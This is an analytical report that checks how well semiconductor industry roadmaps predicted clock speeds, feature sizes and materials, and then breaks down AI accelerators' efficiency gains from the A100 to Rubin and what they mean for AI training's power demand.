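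Many readers took the numbers as promises anyway. In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (Muehlhauser, 2014), DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories and an ITRS member since 2005, compared the clock projections of the 2003, 2005 and 2007 editions with the 4.0 gigahertz of a processor on sale in 2014. The 2003 and 2005 projections were about seven times that speed, and the 2007 projection was about twice it. He argued that if the ITRS represents the industry, then the industry had been telling customers to expect progress through faster clocks.

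DeBenedictis also described the opposite misreading, in which the popular press treats the energy in the roadmap's last column as the lowest a computation can ever use. He put that energy at about 50,000 kT per logic operation with typical wiring, far above the thermal limits. The column marks the end of a 15-year table and has no physical significance.

### When heat entered the clock projections

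One researcher asked people in the industry which reading was right. For a forecasting project, he had compared the projected clock speeds and supply voltages in the 2001, 2003, 2005 and 2007 editions, and found the first three far more optimistic than the 2007 edition. He also found that the design group gave three reasons why clock speeds could not keep doubling in 2001 and four in both 2003 and 2005, but added a limit on total power only in 2007. This puzzled him, because Dennard's 1974 paper had already described the leakage problem.

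He emailed several industry insiders to ask whether the earlier editions had failed to foresee that clock speeds would stop rising, or whether the working groups had kept ambitious targets until they had to abandon them. Most replies explained the physics, and only Robert Dennard addressed the question. He wrote that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", that predicting the future is difficult, and that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

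Dennard's reply suggests a motive for optimism but does not settle the question. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014), people announced the end of optical lithography as early as 1977 and again in 1986, but manufacturers were still using it in 2014. A working group that forecast the end of a trend too early could discourage research that would have continued it. Kahng gave a similar reason for keeping some clock growth in the 2007 model.

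The researcher's finding needs two corrections. First, power already affected other parts of the 2001 edition. The design group fixed the chip's area because packages could not remove the heat of a larger chip. Second, a table of market demands in the same ITRS chapter lists power for computers as "flat to decreasing", driven by cost, and speed as doubling every two years. The 2003 ITRS chapter repeats both entries. The design group therefore knew that buyers wanted constant power while it was projecting clock speeds that would have required far more.

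The second correction is that heat was on the list of clock limits by 2005, and probably from 2003, when the list grew from three reasons to four. In 2007 the design group included heat among the reasons "noted in the 2001 ITRS", although the 2001 list does not mention it.

In 2007 the calculation changed to start from a fixed power budget. The researcher was right that power had no effect on the projected clock speeds before then, but ignorance was not the reason. Anyone using a roadmap can learn more from the terms in the formula behind a table than from the warnings printed next to it.

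### Dates of technology generations

The roadmaps of the 1990s were too cautious about how fast features would shrink. Slides from the University of Texas at Austin reprint the 1994 US roadmap, which projected the 180-nanometre generation for 2001, 130 nanometres for 2004 and 100 nanometres for 2007. Intel began selling 180-nanometre processors in 1999, 130-nanometre ones in 2001 and 90-nanometre ones in early 2004, two to three years ahead of those dates. The 1994 roadmap also underestimated clock speeds, projecting 500 megahertz for 2001, when the Pentium 4 reached 2 gigahertz.

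Later editions moved the dates earlier, and companies still seemed to beat them. The 2001 edition placed the 22-nanometre generation in 2016, but Intel sold its first "22-nanometre" processors in 2012. Semiconductor Engineering also wrote that the industry tended to reach new generations sooner than the ITRS expected.

However, much of this lead comes from how generations are named. The ITRS defined a generation by the half-pitch of the wiring in memory chips, but by the 2000s processor makers were using names that no longer matched any dimension. EDACafe (2020) reported that, by the IRDS's definition, the industry's "5-nanometre" generation corresponds to 18 nanometres. The table therefore compares the 2001 projections with the physical dimensions of the tightest wiring layer and shortest transistor gate in Intel's newest process each year.

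| Year | Intel's name | Wiring half-pitch, projected (nm) | Actual (nm) | Gate length, projected (nm) | Actual (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 90 nm | 90 | 110 | 37 | 45 |
| 2007 | 45 nm | 65 | 80 | 25 | 35 |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 45 | 56 | 18 | 30 |
| 2013 | 22 nm | 32 | 40 | 13 | 26 |
| 2016 | 14 nm | 22 | 26 | 9 | 20 |

The wiring was 18 to 25 percent larger than projected in every year. At the roadmap's pace of shrinking to 0.7 times its size every three years, the wiring was less than two years late, and the delay did not grow between 2004 and 2016. Other manufacturers were further behind. TSMC's most advanced process in 2016 had a half-pitch of about 32 nanometres, 45 percent above the projection. Memory makers were ahead of the roadmap. Samsung began producing 20-nanometre memory chips in 2014.

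The roadmap's error in gate length grew from a factor of 1.2 in 2004 to 2.2 in 2016. A short gate controls its transistor poorly, so the transistor leaks more current when off. Chipmakers stopped shortening gates when this leakage became too high. The roadmap was therefore accurate for a dimension that depends mainly on printing and too optimistic for one that also depends on power.

Later editions were not always more accurate. The 2001 edition projected a half-pitch of 32 nanometres for 2013, and the 2011 edition projected 27, but the actual figure was 40. Between the two editions, the working groups had moved the dates earlier, in line with the industry's faster sequence of node names.

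### Transistor density

Transistor density can be checked using the 2001 rules for the model server chip. The rules start at the 180-nanometre generation with one core of 25 million transistors and 2 megabytes of cache. At nine bits per byte and six transistors per bit, the cache has 113 million transistors. The number of cores and the amount of cache double with each generation, so the chip has 276 million transistors in 2001, 4.4 billion in 2013 and 8.8 billion in 2016. Its area stays at 310 square millimetres.

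| Server chip | Transistors (billion) | Area (mm²) | Transistors per mm² (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 model for 2013 | 4.4 | 310 | 14.3 |
| Intel Xeon E5-2697 v2 (2013) | 4.3 | 541 | 8.0 |
| 2001 model for 2016 | 8.8 | 310 | 28.5 |
| Intel Xeon E5-2699 v4 (2016) | 7.2 | 456 | 15.8 |

The projected number of transistors was 3 percent too high for 2013 and 23 percent too high for 2016, but the projected density was 1.8 times the actual density in both years. Intel made up most of the difference by making larger chips. The shortfall in density matches the ITRS's later measurement that density grew 1.6 times per generation.

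### Insulators, lithography and wafers

Projections that depended on a new material or a new kind of machine missed by more than projections for wiring, and they were nearly always too early. In the next table, the low-k row is from the 1994 US roadmap, the memory row is from the 2000 ITRS update as Semiconductor Engineering reports it, and the other rows are from the 2001 ITRS edition.

| Item | Projection | Outcome |
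|---|---|---|
| Low-k wire insulators | dielectric constant below 2 in 2004 | about 3 in 2004 |
| High-k gate insulators | needed by about 2005, first in low-power chips | 2007, first in fast processors |
| Double-gate and fin-shaped transistors | possibly in production by about 2007 | 2011 |
| 450 mm wafers | a challenge for the years after 2007 | none in volume production by 2026 |
| Memory's share of chip area | 94% in 2014 | well under half on server processors |

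The insulators between wires matter most for power. They need a low dielectric constant (k) to reduce the wires' capacitance, whereas a gate insulator needs a high one. The lowest possible value is 1, for empty space. If k stays at 3 instead of falling to 2 as planned, wire capacitance and the energy used to charge the wires are both 50 percent higher than expected.

Suppliers lowered k mostly by adding pores, which make the material weak and easy to damage during manufacturing. Chipmakers also need denser layers around the insulator to protect it and to stop etching at the right depth. If 80 percent of the capacitance runs through a material with a k of 2.5 and 20 percent through protective layers with a k of 5, the effective k is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.0. Semiconductor Digest's *New ITRS targets k values, structures, and global wiring* (2004) reported that suppliers had materials with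 the required k, but that the materials' other properties made them hard to build into chips.

According to the ITRS's *2013 Interconnect Summary* (2013), the slow introduction of low-k materials was a central issue in the roadmap's 2003 edition. Engineers at SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, warned in *Alternative Strategies May Supplant Low-k Materials Development for Future ICs* (2004) that an effective k below 2.5 might cost too much for many designs. SEMATECH's Klaus Pfeifer said that suppliers and the industry had for years tried "to drive relentlessly toward lower and lower k-values".

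The main risk of a roadmap that coordinates companies is that they may spend heavily on a target nobody can reach. In a comment under a Semiconductor Digest report on the 2013 edition, an anonymous reader who had worked on low-k materials called 15 years of low-k projections "completely unrealistic". He estimated that the industry had wasted over a billion dollars. He gave no evidence for the sum and had been on one side of the dispute, but the ITRS's own account supports him on the projections.

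The roadmaps greatly underestimated how far manufacturers would stretch 193-nanometre light in lithography, and they were too optimistic about when extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light would be ready. In 2001 the working groups still planned to compare light sources of 248, 193 and 157 nanometres, but the industry soon abandoned 157 nanometres and kept extending the use of 193. Roadmaps of the early 2000s listed EUV, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, as a candidate for generations due around 2010. Semiconductor Engineering noted in 2014 that its introduction kept being delayed, and Samsung and TSMC first used it in volume production in 2018 and 2019.

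Wafers larger than 300 millimetres failed for economic reasons. The first US roadmap expected wafers of up to 400 millimetres by 2007, according to *Looking to the Future*, and the ITRS later planned for 450 millimetres. A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one, but the larger size saves money only on tools that treat the whole wafer at once. Semiconductor Engineering reported that 80 percent of wafer cost came from tools whose processing time grows with wafer area. The cost per unit of area would then fall to 0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 2.25 = 0.89 of its previous value, a saving of at most 11 percent before counting the higher price of the new machines.

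The 94 percent figure for memory was too high by more than a factor of two. Intel's Xeon E5-2697 v2 has 30 megabytes of shared cache, which takes about 1.7 billion of its 4.3 billion transistors. That is 39 percent of the transistors and a smaller share of the area, since memory cells are compact. The projection reflected a worry that engineers could not design logic fast enough to fill the chips. In a related 2001 calculation, the design group assumed that engineers could design only 42 percent more logic with each generation while the chip's capacity doubled. Logic's share would then fall to 0.71 of its previous value each generation, reaching 18 percent after five, and memory would fill the rest. In practice, designers copied finished cores and added graphics and other units, so memory did not fill the chips.

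### Did the roadmaps predict the 3D transistor?

EDACafe wrote that the IRDS had a proven record of reliable prediction. As evidence, it said the ITRS had predicted strained silicon, high-k insulators with metal gates, and fin-shaped transistors (FinFETs) as early as 1998. Gargini credits the ITRS with helping to bring the same three changes into production.

The claim is fair about the direction technology would take, but weaker as a forecast. The 2001 summary listed double-gate transistors and FinFETs as architectures that manufacturers might adopt by about 2007, which was four years too early. In the same edition, the design group wrote that it had included such transistors only as "research devices", and it based its processor model on conventional flat transistors. The committee also said it did not intend to identify the solutions the industry was most likely to adopt. A document that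 lists several candidates without ranking them will usually include the eventual winner, so a fair count of its successes and failures would include candidates that failed, such as 157-nanometre lithography.

The IRDS forecast for the next change of transistor was more accurate. The 2018 edition placed the start of the move from FinFETs to gate-all-around transistors after 2022, according to HPCwire's *IEEE Releases Expansive 2018 Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2019). Samsung began producing them in mid-2022 and TSMC in late 2025. But the forecast was for only about four years ahead, and manufacturers were already developing the transistors. The 2013 edition's long-term forecast that chipmakers would stack several layers of transistors has come true for flash memory but not yet for processors.

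### A fair test

A list of hits and misses depends on which examples one picks. A fair test would include every projection of a given quantity and record how many years ahead it was made and how large its error was. The error is best measured as the natural logarithm of the projected value divided by the actual one. A projection of double the actual value then scores +0.69 and a projection of half the actual value scores −0.69, so overestimates and underestimates by the same factor count equally. The average score shows the bias, and the spread shows the uncertainty.

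A quantity that changes smoothly is easy to predict, so the roadmap's errors should also be compared with those of simple rules. The table compares the 2001 edition's values for 2016 with two such rules, both starting from the edition's own values for 2001. The first continues the pace of the late 1990s, with a new generation every two years that doubles clock speed and transistor count, shrinks lengths by 30% and lowers voltage by 15%. The second assumes that nothing changes after 2001.

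| Quantity in 2016 | Actual | 2001 edition | Late-1990s pace | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock (GHz) | 4.2 | 28.8 (7× too high) | 305 (73× too high) | 1.7 (2.5× too low) |
| Supply voltage (V) | 1.2 | 0.4 (3× too low) | 0.33 (3.7× too low) | 1.1 (1.1× too low) |
| Wiring half-pitch (nm) | 26 | 22 (1.2× too small) | 10 (2.5× too small) | 150 (5.8× too large) |
| Transistors per server chip (billion) | 7.2 | 8.8 (1.2× too high) | 50 (7× too high) | 0.28 (26× too low) |

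The 2001 edition was more accurate than an extrapolation of the late-1990s pace on all four quantities, by a factor of about ten on clock speed. It was less accurate than assuming no change on clock speed and voltage, the two quantities tied most closely to power. The comparison also depends on which trend is extrapolated. If lengths shrink to 0.7 times their previous value every three years instead of every two, the projected half-pitch for 2016 is 25 nanometres, closer to the actual value than the roadmap's 22.

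How large an error is normal for a technology forecast is a question that Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues took up in 2013. They fitted simple formulas to early data for 62 technologies, predicted the later data and measured the errors. Formulas in which cost falls at a steady yearly rate, or with each doubling of total production, did well. Farmer and François Lafond then worked out in 2016 how errors should grow with time if a technology follows a steady trend plus random yearly deviations. When forecasters estimate the trend from m years of data and look τ years ahead, the typical error in logarithms is:

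Error = K × √(τ + τ² ÷ m)

K is the typical deviation in a single year. The first term comes from future deviations. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which grows with every year the forecaster extends the trend.

Suppose K is 0.1, or roughly 10 percent a year, and the trend comes from 15 years of data. Five years ahead, the typical error is 0.1 × √6.7 = 0.26, or a factor of 1.3. Fifteen years ahead, it is 0.1 × √30 = 0.55, or a factor of 1.7. The 2001 edition's errors for wiring and transistor count are well within this range. The voltage error is about twice the typical size and the clock error 3.5 times. Farmer and Lafond also found that deviations tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes large errors more common than this simple calculation suggests. Even so, an error as large as the clock projection's is more likely to come from a break in the trend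 than from ordinary noise.

Roadmaps are harder to test than ordinary price data. A test should score white, yellow and red cells separately, because the colors mark different levels of confidence. Successive editions are not independent, so the 2001, 2003 and 2005 editions, which all overstated clock speeds for the same reason, count as roughly one failure instead of three. Companies also planned around the roadmap, so a trend it helped sustain would look easy to predict in hindsight.

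No published study seems to have tested the roadmaps this way. DeBenedictis compared three editions with a single year's clock speed, and the researcher who wrote to Dennard compared editions mainly with one another. A full study would need the tables from every edition since 1992, with their colours, and measured dimensions of the chips that companies sold. It would also have to track changes in definitions, since the 1994 "feature size" and a 2020 generation name do not mean the same thing. Even then, only two non-overlapping 15-year periods fit between 1992 and 2026, too few to estimate the typical error of 15-year projections with much confidence.

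## How AI chips raised performance under a power limit

Nvidia rated its 2020 accelerator, the A100, at 312 trillion operations per second for training neural networks. It specifies 35,000 trillion, or 112 times as many, for its 2026 accelerator, Rubin. Better transistors account for only a small part of this increase, because supply voltage barely fell over those six years and the IRDS projected efficiency gains of only about 5 percent a year from transistors and wires. Most of the increase came from more watts per package, shorter number formats, and designs that use less energy on everything other than arithmetic.

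### From the A100 to the H100

A chip's speed is the product of its power and its efficiency:

Operations per second = watts × operations per joule

The gain in speed between two generations is therefore the gain in power times the gain in efficiency. The comparison has to use the same number format for both generations, because an accelerator does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

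Nvidia's datasheets also count operations in two ways. For the A100, NVIDIA (2021) lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 624 trillion "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Users get the higher speed only if they set half of a network's parameters to zero. For the H100 of 2022, NVIDIA lists only the sparse figure, 1,979 trillion, and marks it with an asterisk. Dividing this by the A100's 312 trillion gives a gain of 6.3 times, twice the like-for-like gain of 3.2 times.

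Without sparsity, the A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 400 watts, and the H100 does 989 trillion at 700 watts. The H100 is 3.17 times as fast because it uses 1.75 times the power and does 1.81 times as many operations per joule, so power and efficiency contributed about equally to the gain.

The peak speed on a datasheet comes from a formula:

Peak speed = tensor cores × clock frequency × operations per core per cycle

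A tensor core is a block of circuits that multiplies small matrices, which is most of the work in a neural network. Zhang's *H100 white paper* lists 432 tensor cores on the A100 and 528 on the H100. At 1.41 gigahertz and 512 operations per cycle each, the A100's cores reach 312 trillion operations per second. The H100's 989 trillion correspond to 1,024 operations per core per cycle at 1.83 gigahertz, the clock frequency that Ho and colleagues use. The H100's rate is 3.17 times as high because it has 1.22 times as many cores, its clock is 1.30 times as fast, and each core does twice as many operations per cycle.

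Doubling the arithmetic units in each core improved efficiency most. A core needs about the same control circuits whether it contains 256 multipliers or 512. TechInsights' *Nvidia Hopper Leaps Ahead* describes the added power as modest. The faster clock reduced efficiency, because a higher frequency usually needs a higher voltage.

Better transistors account for part of the 1.81-fold efficiency gain. Nvidia moved from TSMC's 7-nanometre process to a custom version of its 5-nanometre one. TSMC claimed that the newer process used 30 percent less power at the same speed, a 1.43-fold efficiency gain, or ran 15 percent faster at the same power, a 1.15-fold gain. Nvidia raised the clock by 30 percent, so the transistors' contribution was probably between the two.

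| Source of the gain, A100 to H100 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Power, 400 to 700 W | 1.75 |
| Better transistors | 1.15–1.43 |
| Number format (16 bits on both) | 1.00 |
| Architecture and circuits (the remainder) | 1.27–1.57 |
| Total | 3.17 |

A developer who also switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training on the H100 gains another factor of 2, for a total of 6.3. This equals the figure mistakenly taken from the sparse rating, but this gain is real if the model trains equally well at 8 bits.

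The formula for peak speed doesn't include power, so the efficiency calculated from a datasheet depends on which version of a chip is used. Nvidia sold the A100 as a 250-watt plug-in card and as a 400-watt module, and listed 312 trillion operations per second for both. The H100 card does 756 trillion operations per second at 350 watts, while the H100 module is 31 percent faster but uses twice the power. By these figures the H100 card is about 1.5 times as efficient as the module, although it may not hold its peak speed for long at 350 watts. From the A100 to the H100, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.8 for modules and 1.7 for cards. The factor is only 1.1 when comparing the A100 card with the H100 module, and 2.8 when comparing the A100 module with the H100 card.

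### Blackwell and Rubin

The same calculation works for later generations. Nvidia rates the 1,200-watt version of Blackwell (2024) at 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Rubin is best compared with Blackwell at 4 bits, where Blackwell does 10,000 trillion operations per second and Rubin does 35,000. The table uses Rubin's reported power of 1,800 to 2,300 watts.

| Step | Format | Speed | Power | Operations per joule |
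|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 16-bit | × 3.17 | × 1.75 | × 1.81 |
| H100 to Blackwell | 16-bit | × 2.53 | × 1.71 | × 1.47 |
| Blackwell to Rubin | 4-bit | × 3.5 | × 1.5–1.9 | × 1.8–2.3 |

Little of Blackwell's efficiency gain comes from new transistors, because Nvidia makes the chip with a refined version of the H100's process. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors on two dies, and the H100 has 80 billion on one. Both do about 12 trillion 16-bit operations per second per billion transistors, but the H100 draws 8.8 watts per billion and Blackwell draws 5.8. The likely reasons are a lower operating voltage, better circuits and the refined process, but the published figures do not show how much each contributed. AMD also used more silicon with fewer watts per transistor to fit 192 cores into a server processor's power limit.

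The 112-fold increase in advertised speed from the A100 to Rubin is the product of three factors. Power rose by a factor of 4.5 to 5.8, and operations per joule in a fixed format rose by a factor of 4.9 to 6.2, where the higher power figure goes with the lower efficiency figure. The change from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic contributed a factor of 4, almost as much as six years of improvements in transistors and design combined.

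### The trend across AI chips

Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* dataset provides a longer record. It covers more than 180 accelerators that developers used to train notable AI models or that manufacturers clearly built for machine learning. Its speed and power figures come mostly from datasheets, so the efficiency trend describes peak speed per rated watt, not what the chips achieve in use.

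Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that energy efficiency for 16-bit arithmetic improves 40 percent a year, doubling about every two years. Epoch AI's 2026 overview, *What you need to know about AI chips*, also gives 40 percent a year, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years. The overview's two figures are inconsistent, because efficiency doubles in 2.1 years at 40 percent a year and in 2.7 years at 29 percent. The table converts the published estimates to the same units.

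| Estimate | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, leading GPUs and TPUs (2024) | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI overview (2026), stated yearly rate | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI overview (2026), stated doubling time | 29% | 2.7 years |
| Epoch AI overview (2026), B200 against A100 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Earlier Epoch study, machine-learning GPUs | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Earlier Epoch study, all GPUs | 29% | 2.7 years |

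The B200 is a version of Blackwell, which performs roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, according to the overview. The last two rows come from a summary by the circuit-board company ALLPCB. In that study, Epoch's researchers resampled their data 1,000 times to obtain uncertainty ranges. This shows how much the result depends on which chips are in the data, but it cannot detect an error that all datasheets share.

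Growth in speed and power offers a check on these rates. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that 16-bit performance grew 36 percent a year. If efficiency had grown 40 percent a year across the same chips, their power would have fallen 3 percent a year, but it rose. The 40 percent rate must therefore describe a narrower group of leading chips.

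According to the overview, speed in that group has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. The power of Nvidia's leading accelerator quadrupled between 2016 and 2024, or 19 percent a year, which leaves about 34 percent a year for efficiency. Epoch AI also collected data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, and their performance per watt also rose by 34 percent a year, almost entirely because of better chips. Both estimates come from the same organisation and rely on similar figures, so the second does not independently confirm the first, but it makes a rate in the low thirties more plausible than 40 percent. Over ten years, efficiency would increase 10-fold at 26 percent a year, 19-fold at 34 percent and 29-fold at 40 percent.

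### Why the chips improved faster than their transistors

Even the lowest of these rates is more than five times the 4.2 to 4.8 percent a year that the IRDS projected for transistors and wires. The IRDS rate covers only the energy of each switching event, and designers also reduced the number of events per operation.

From the A100 to Blackwell, efficiency at 16 bits rose by a factor of 2.7 in four years. Better transistors alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.2 at the IRDS rate, or 1.5 to 1.6 at the 10 to 13 percent a year that TSMC claims for its newest process. Architecture and circuits therefore contributed a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, depending on which transistor rate is right.

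At the 2023 Hot Chips conference, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally broke down a 1,000-fold gain in the speed of a single GPU over ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to sparsity. The manufacturing gain works out to about 10 percent a year, close to the foundries' current claims and twice the IRDS rate.

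Dally started from the K20X of 2012, which did 3.95 trillion 32-bit operations per second at 235 watts. The H100 does 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, which gives the factor of 1,000. But it uses three times the power, so efficiency rose about 340-fold, and the list has no separate entry for power. The factor of 16 for shorter number formats also relies on the square law for multiplication. Real accelerators gain only twofold per halving, so going from 32 to 8 bits would give a factor of 4. If the total is right, the other factor of 4 should be credited to architecture or power.

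Complex instructions save energy by spreading each instruction's fixed energy overhead over many operations. The ordinary core in Taylor's comparison spent about 56 picojoules of overhead on each instruction. If one instruction starts 1,024 operations, that overhead adds only about 0.05 picojoules to each operation.

### Energy for moving data

At its peak speed, an H100 draws 700 watts and performs 989 trillion operations per second, or 0.71 picojoules per operation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the arithmetic takes about 0.15 picojoules per operation, which adds up to about 150 watts. The other 550 watts go to moving data, control, leakage, memory and the links to other chips. Even if the arithmetic used no energy, the chip would do only 27 percent more operations per joule.

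Ho and colleagues also list the energy needed to move a bit across the chip and to another chip. The table compares these with their figure for external memory and expresses all three as equivalent numbers of 16-bit operations. The values are rough guides because they vary with the hardware and the task.

| Step | Energy per bit | Energy per 16-bit number | Equivalent number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
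| Across the chip | 0.6 pJ | 9.6 pJ | 64 |
| From external memory | 5 pJ | 80 pJ | 530 |
| To another chip | 1–10 pJ | 16–160 pJ | 110–1,100 |

Memory takes a growing share of an accelerator's power. The H100 can read 3.35 terabytes, or 27 trillion bits, per second, which takes 134 watts at 5 picojoules per bit. At the same energy per bit, Blackwell's 8 terabytes per second would take 320 watts. The 22 terabytes per second that Nvidia specifies for Rubin would take 880 watts, or 38 to 49 percent of its reported power. Newer memory uses less energy per bit, so the real figures are lower, but memory makers have to keep cutting the energy per bit to hold memory's share of power constant.

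Accelerators work well despite the energy needed to move data because matrix multiplication uses each number many times. Multiplying two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices takes 17 billion operations, but the two inputs and the result contain only 12.6 million numbers, or 25 megabytes at 16 bits each. All three matrices fit in the H100's 50-megabyte cache, which NVIDIA included to reduce trips to memory. If each number moves between memory and the chip once, the transfers use 1.0 millijoule and the arithmetic uses 2.6 millijoules.

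When a chip generates text for a single user, it reads every parameter of the model from memory for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition. Fetching a 16-bit parameter takes 80 picojoules and the two operations take 0.3, so more than 99 percent of this energy goes to memory.

Such a task is also slow. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends an analysis that compares a chip's memory bandwidth with its speed of computation:

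Attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

With one user and 16-bit parameters, the H100 does one operation per byte it reads from memory, so it reaches 3.35 trillion operations per second, about 0.3 percent of its peak. Operators therefore serve many users in a batch, so the chip reads each parameter once for all of them. A batch of 64 users raises the speed to 214 trillion operations per second, or 22 percent of the peak. Reaching the peak would take about 295 users, and more in practice, because each user's conversation also takes up memory bandwidth.

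For work limited by memory bandwidth, the H100 was a much smaller advance than its peak speed suggests. It had 1.64 times the bandwidth of the 80-gigabyte A100 and 1.75 times the rated power. Unless the H100 draws well below its rated power on such work, it does no more work per joule than the A100. Blackwell did better, with 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth and 2.5 times its 16-bit speed.

### From the chip to the data centre

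Epoch AI estimated how much power equipment other than GPUs adds in an AI data centre running at full load, mostly from Nvidia's specifications for Blackwell systems. The rest of the server, such as processors and links, raises power to 1.53 times that of the GPUs alone. Network switches and other computing equipment multiply this by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply multiply the result by 1.4.

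| What the power includes | Power relative to the GPUs | 16-bit operations per joule at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell GPUs only | 1.00 | 2.1 trillion |
| Servers | 1.53 | 1.4 trillion |
| All computing equipment | 1.74 | 1.2 trillion |
| Whole data centre | 2.44 | 0.85 trillion |

GPUs therefore account for about 40 percent of the total. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives 50 to 60 percent for the data centres of the largest cloud companies, in a discussion of an International Energy Agency report. Much of the difference may come from cooling. Epoch's factor of 1.4 for cooling and losses applies at peak load, and the largest operators add far less over a whole year. With a factor of 1.1, the GPUs' share would be 52 percent.

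Low utilisation reduces delivered efficiency further. Suppose the GPUs run at 40 percent of their peak speed on average while the site draws 80 percent of its peak power, because idle chips still use electricity. The data centre then does 0.43 trillion operations per joule, about a fifth of the datasheet figure. Accelerators from Cerebras, SambaNova and Intel use 10 to 60 percent more power at idle than GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, so they have to stay busier to reach their datasheet efficiency.

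Better software can raise efficiency without a new chip. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a program that prepares all of a model's text generation in advance as one continuous GPU task. On a single B200 server, it produced up to 500 tokens per second for each user, about a threefold speed-up. The gain in energy efficiency may be smaller.

### Which gains are running out

AI developers went from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits in about a decade, and according to the Epoch overview, there is little or no room to go further. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number only 16. To make 4 bits usable, Nvidia's format adds a shared 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number. A 2-bit format with the same scale factors would take 2.5 bits per number, and each number could have only four values. Even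 if models could train at that precision, it would reduce the bits the chip moves by a factor of only 1.8 compared with the 4-bit format.

Complex instructions can also save little more energy once the overhead per operation is 0.05 picojoules and the arithmetic uses 0.15. Nvidia's datasheets have listed a factor of 2 gain from sparsity since 2020, but dense models don't benefit from it.

Chip makers mostly point to data movement as the next source of gains. According to Turing Post, Nvidia presents Rubin as a system for workloads that depend on communication, and stresses fast links within the rack and high utilisation. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes another approach, Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, which runs the compute-heavy phase of answering a request on one set of GPUs and the memory-heavy phase on another. This raises utilisation without changing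 the chips' peak speed.

Some evidence suggests that gains of this kind are arriving. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports on an index that counts memory and links between chips as well as arithmetic. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips in use, so they don't directly measure energy efficiency. Still, the difference suggests that memory and links on newer chips improved faster than arithmetic did.

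McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* examined 13 technologies that could lower the cost of running AI models. They include processes below 2 nanometres, packages that place more memory close to the processor, and chips built only for running trained models. Some are already available and others are in pilot projects. Moving data a shorter distance takes less energy. If memory makers cut the energy per bit from 5 to 2.5 picojoules, Rubin would use 440 watts less at full bandwidth, about a fifth of its reported power.

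These methods also have limits. SemiAnalysis notes that memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, but memory latency, the delay before the first data arrive, has not improved. Splitting work between chips also creates new data traffic that uses 1 to 10 picojoules per bit. Better utilisation can close the gap between delivered and peak efficiency only once.

Continuing the trend of 30 percent a year for another decade would require a 14-fold gain in operations per joule. Transistors would contribute a factor of 1.6 if they improved by 5 percent a year, or 3.4 at the 13 percent that TSMC's claims imply. Halving the length of the number format again, if models still work well enough with it, would add at most a factor of 1.8. Architecture, packaging and memory would then have to supply a factor of 2.3 to 4.7, or 4 to 8.5 without shorter numbers. At the pace of 2020 to 2024,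 architecture and circuits would contribute a factor of 3.4 to 7 in a decade, so the trend could continue without shorter numbers only if designers kept finding savings nearly as fast as they did then, or faster.

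## What chip efficiency implies for the growth of AI computing

Each year, AI chips do roughly 30 to 40 percent more operations per joule, but developers put four to five times as much computation into their largest models. More electricity has to make up most of the difference. Anyone who forecasts the growth of AI computing or its power demand therefore needs an assumption about chip efficiency, just as the roadmap groups needed one about supply voltage.

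### Computation, energy and running time

Forecasters start from an identity:

Computation = power × operations per joule × running time

Computation equals energy times operations per joule, and energy is power times running time. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100 accelerators for 72 days. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), each accelerator needed 1,700 watts including its share of servers, networks and cooling, or 27 megawatts for the whole cluster. At that power, the cluster uses 1.7 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 47 gigawatt-hours, in 72 days. The training took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 2.4 × 10¹¹ per joule.

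The H100's peak speed divided by 1,700 watts gives 5.8 × 10¹¹ operations per second per watt, so Meta achieved about 41 percent of the theoretical efficiency. This is close to the typical training utilisation of 30 to 40 percent given in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute.

Annual growth in training computation equals growth in energy efficiency multiplied by growth in energy use. If computation grows by a factor of 5 a year and efficiency by a factor of 1.4, energy use has to grow by a factor of 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6. After three years, computation is 125 times as large, efficiency is 2.7 times as high and energy use is 46 times as large. Keeping energy use constant would take a fivefold gain in efficiency every year.

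Developers can use the extra energy by drawing more power or by training for longer. If training runs stay the same length, power grows as fast as energy, 3.6-fold a year. If runs get 26 percent longer each year, as EPRI found for notable models since 2010, power grows 2.8-fold a year.

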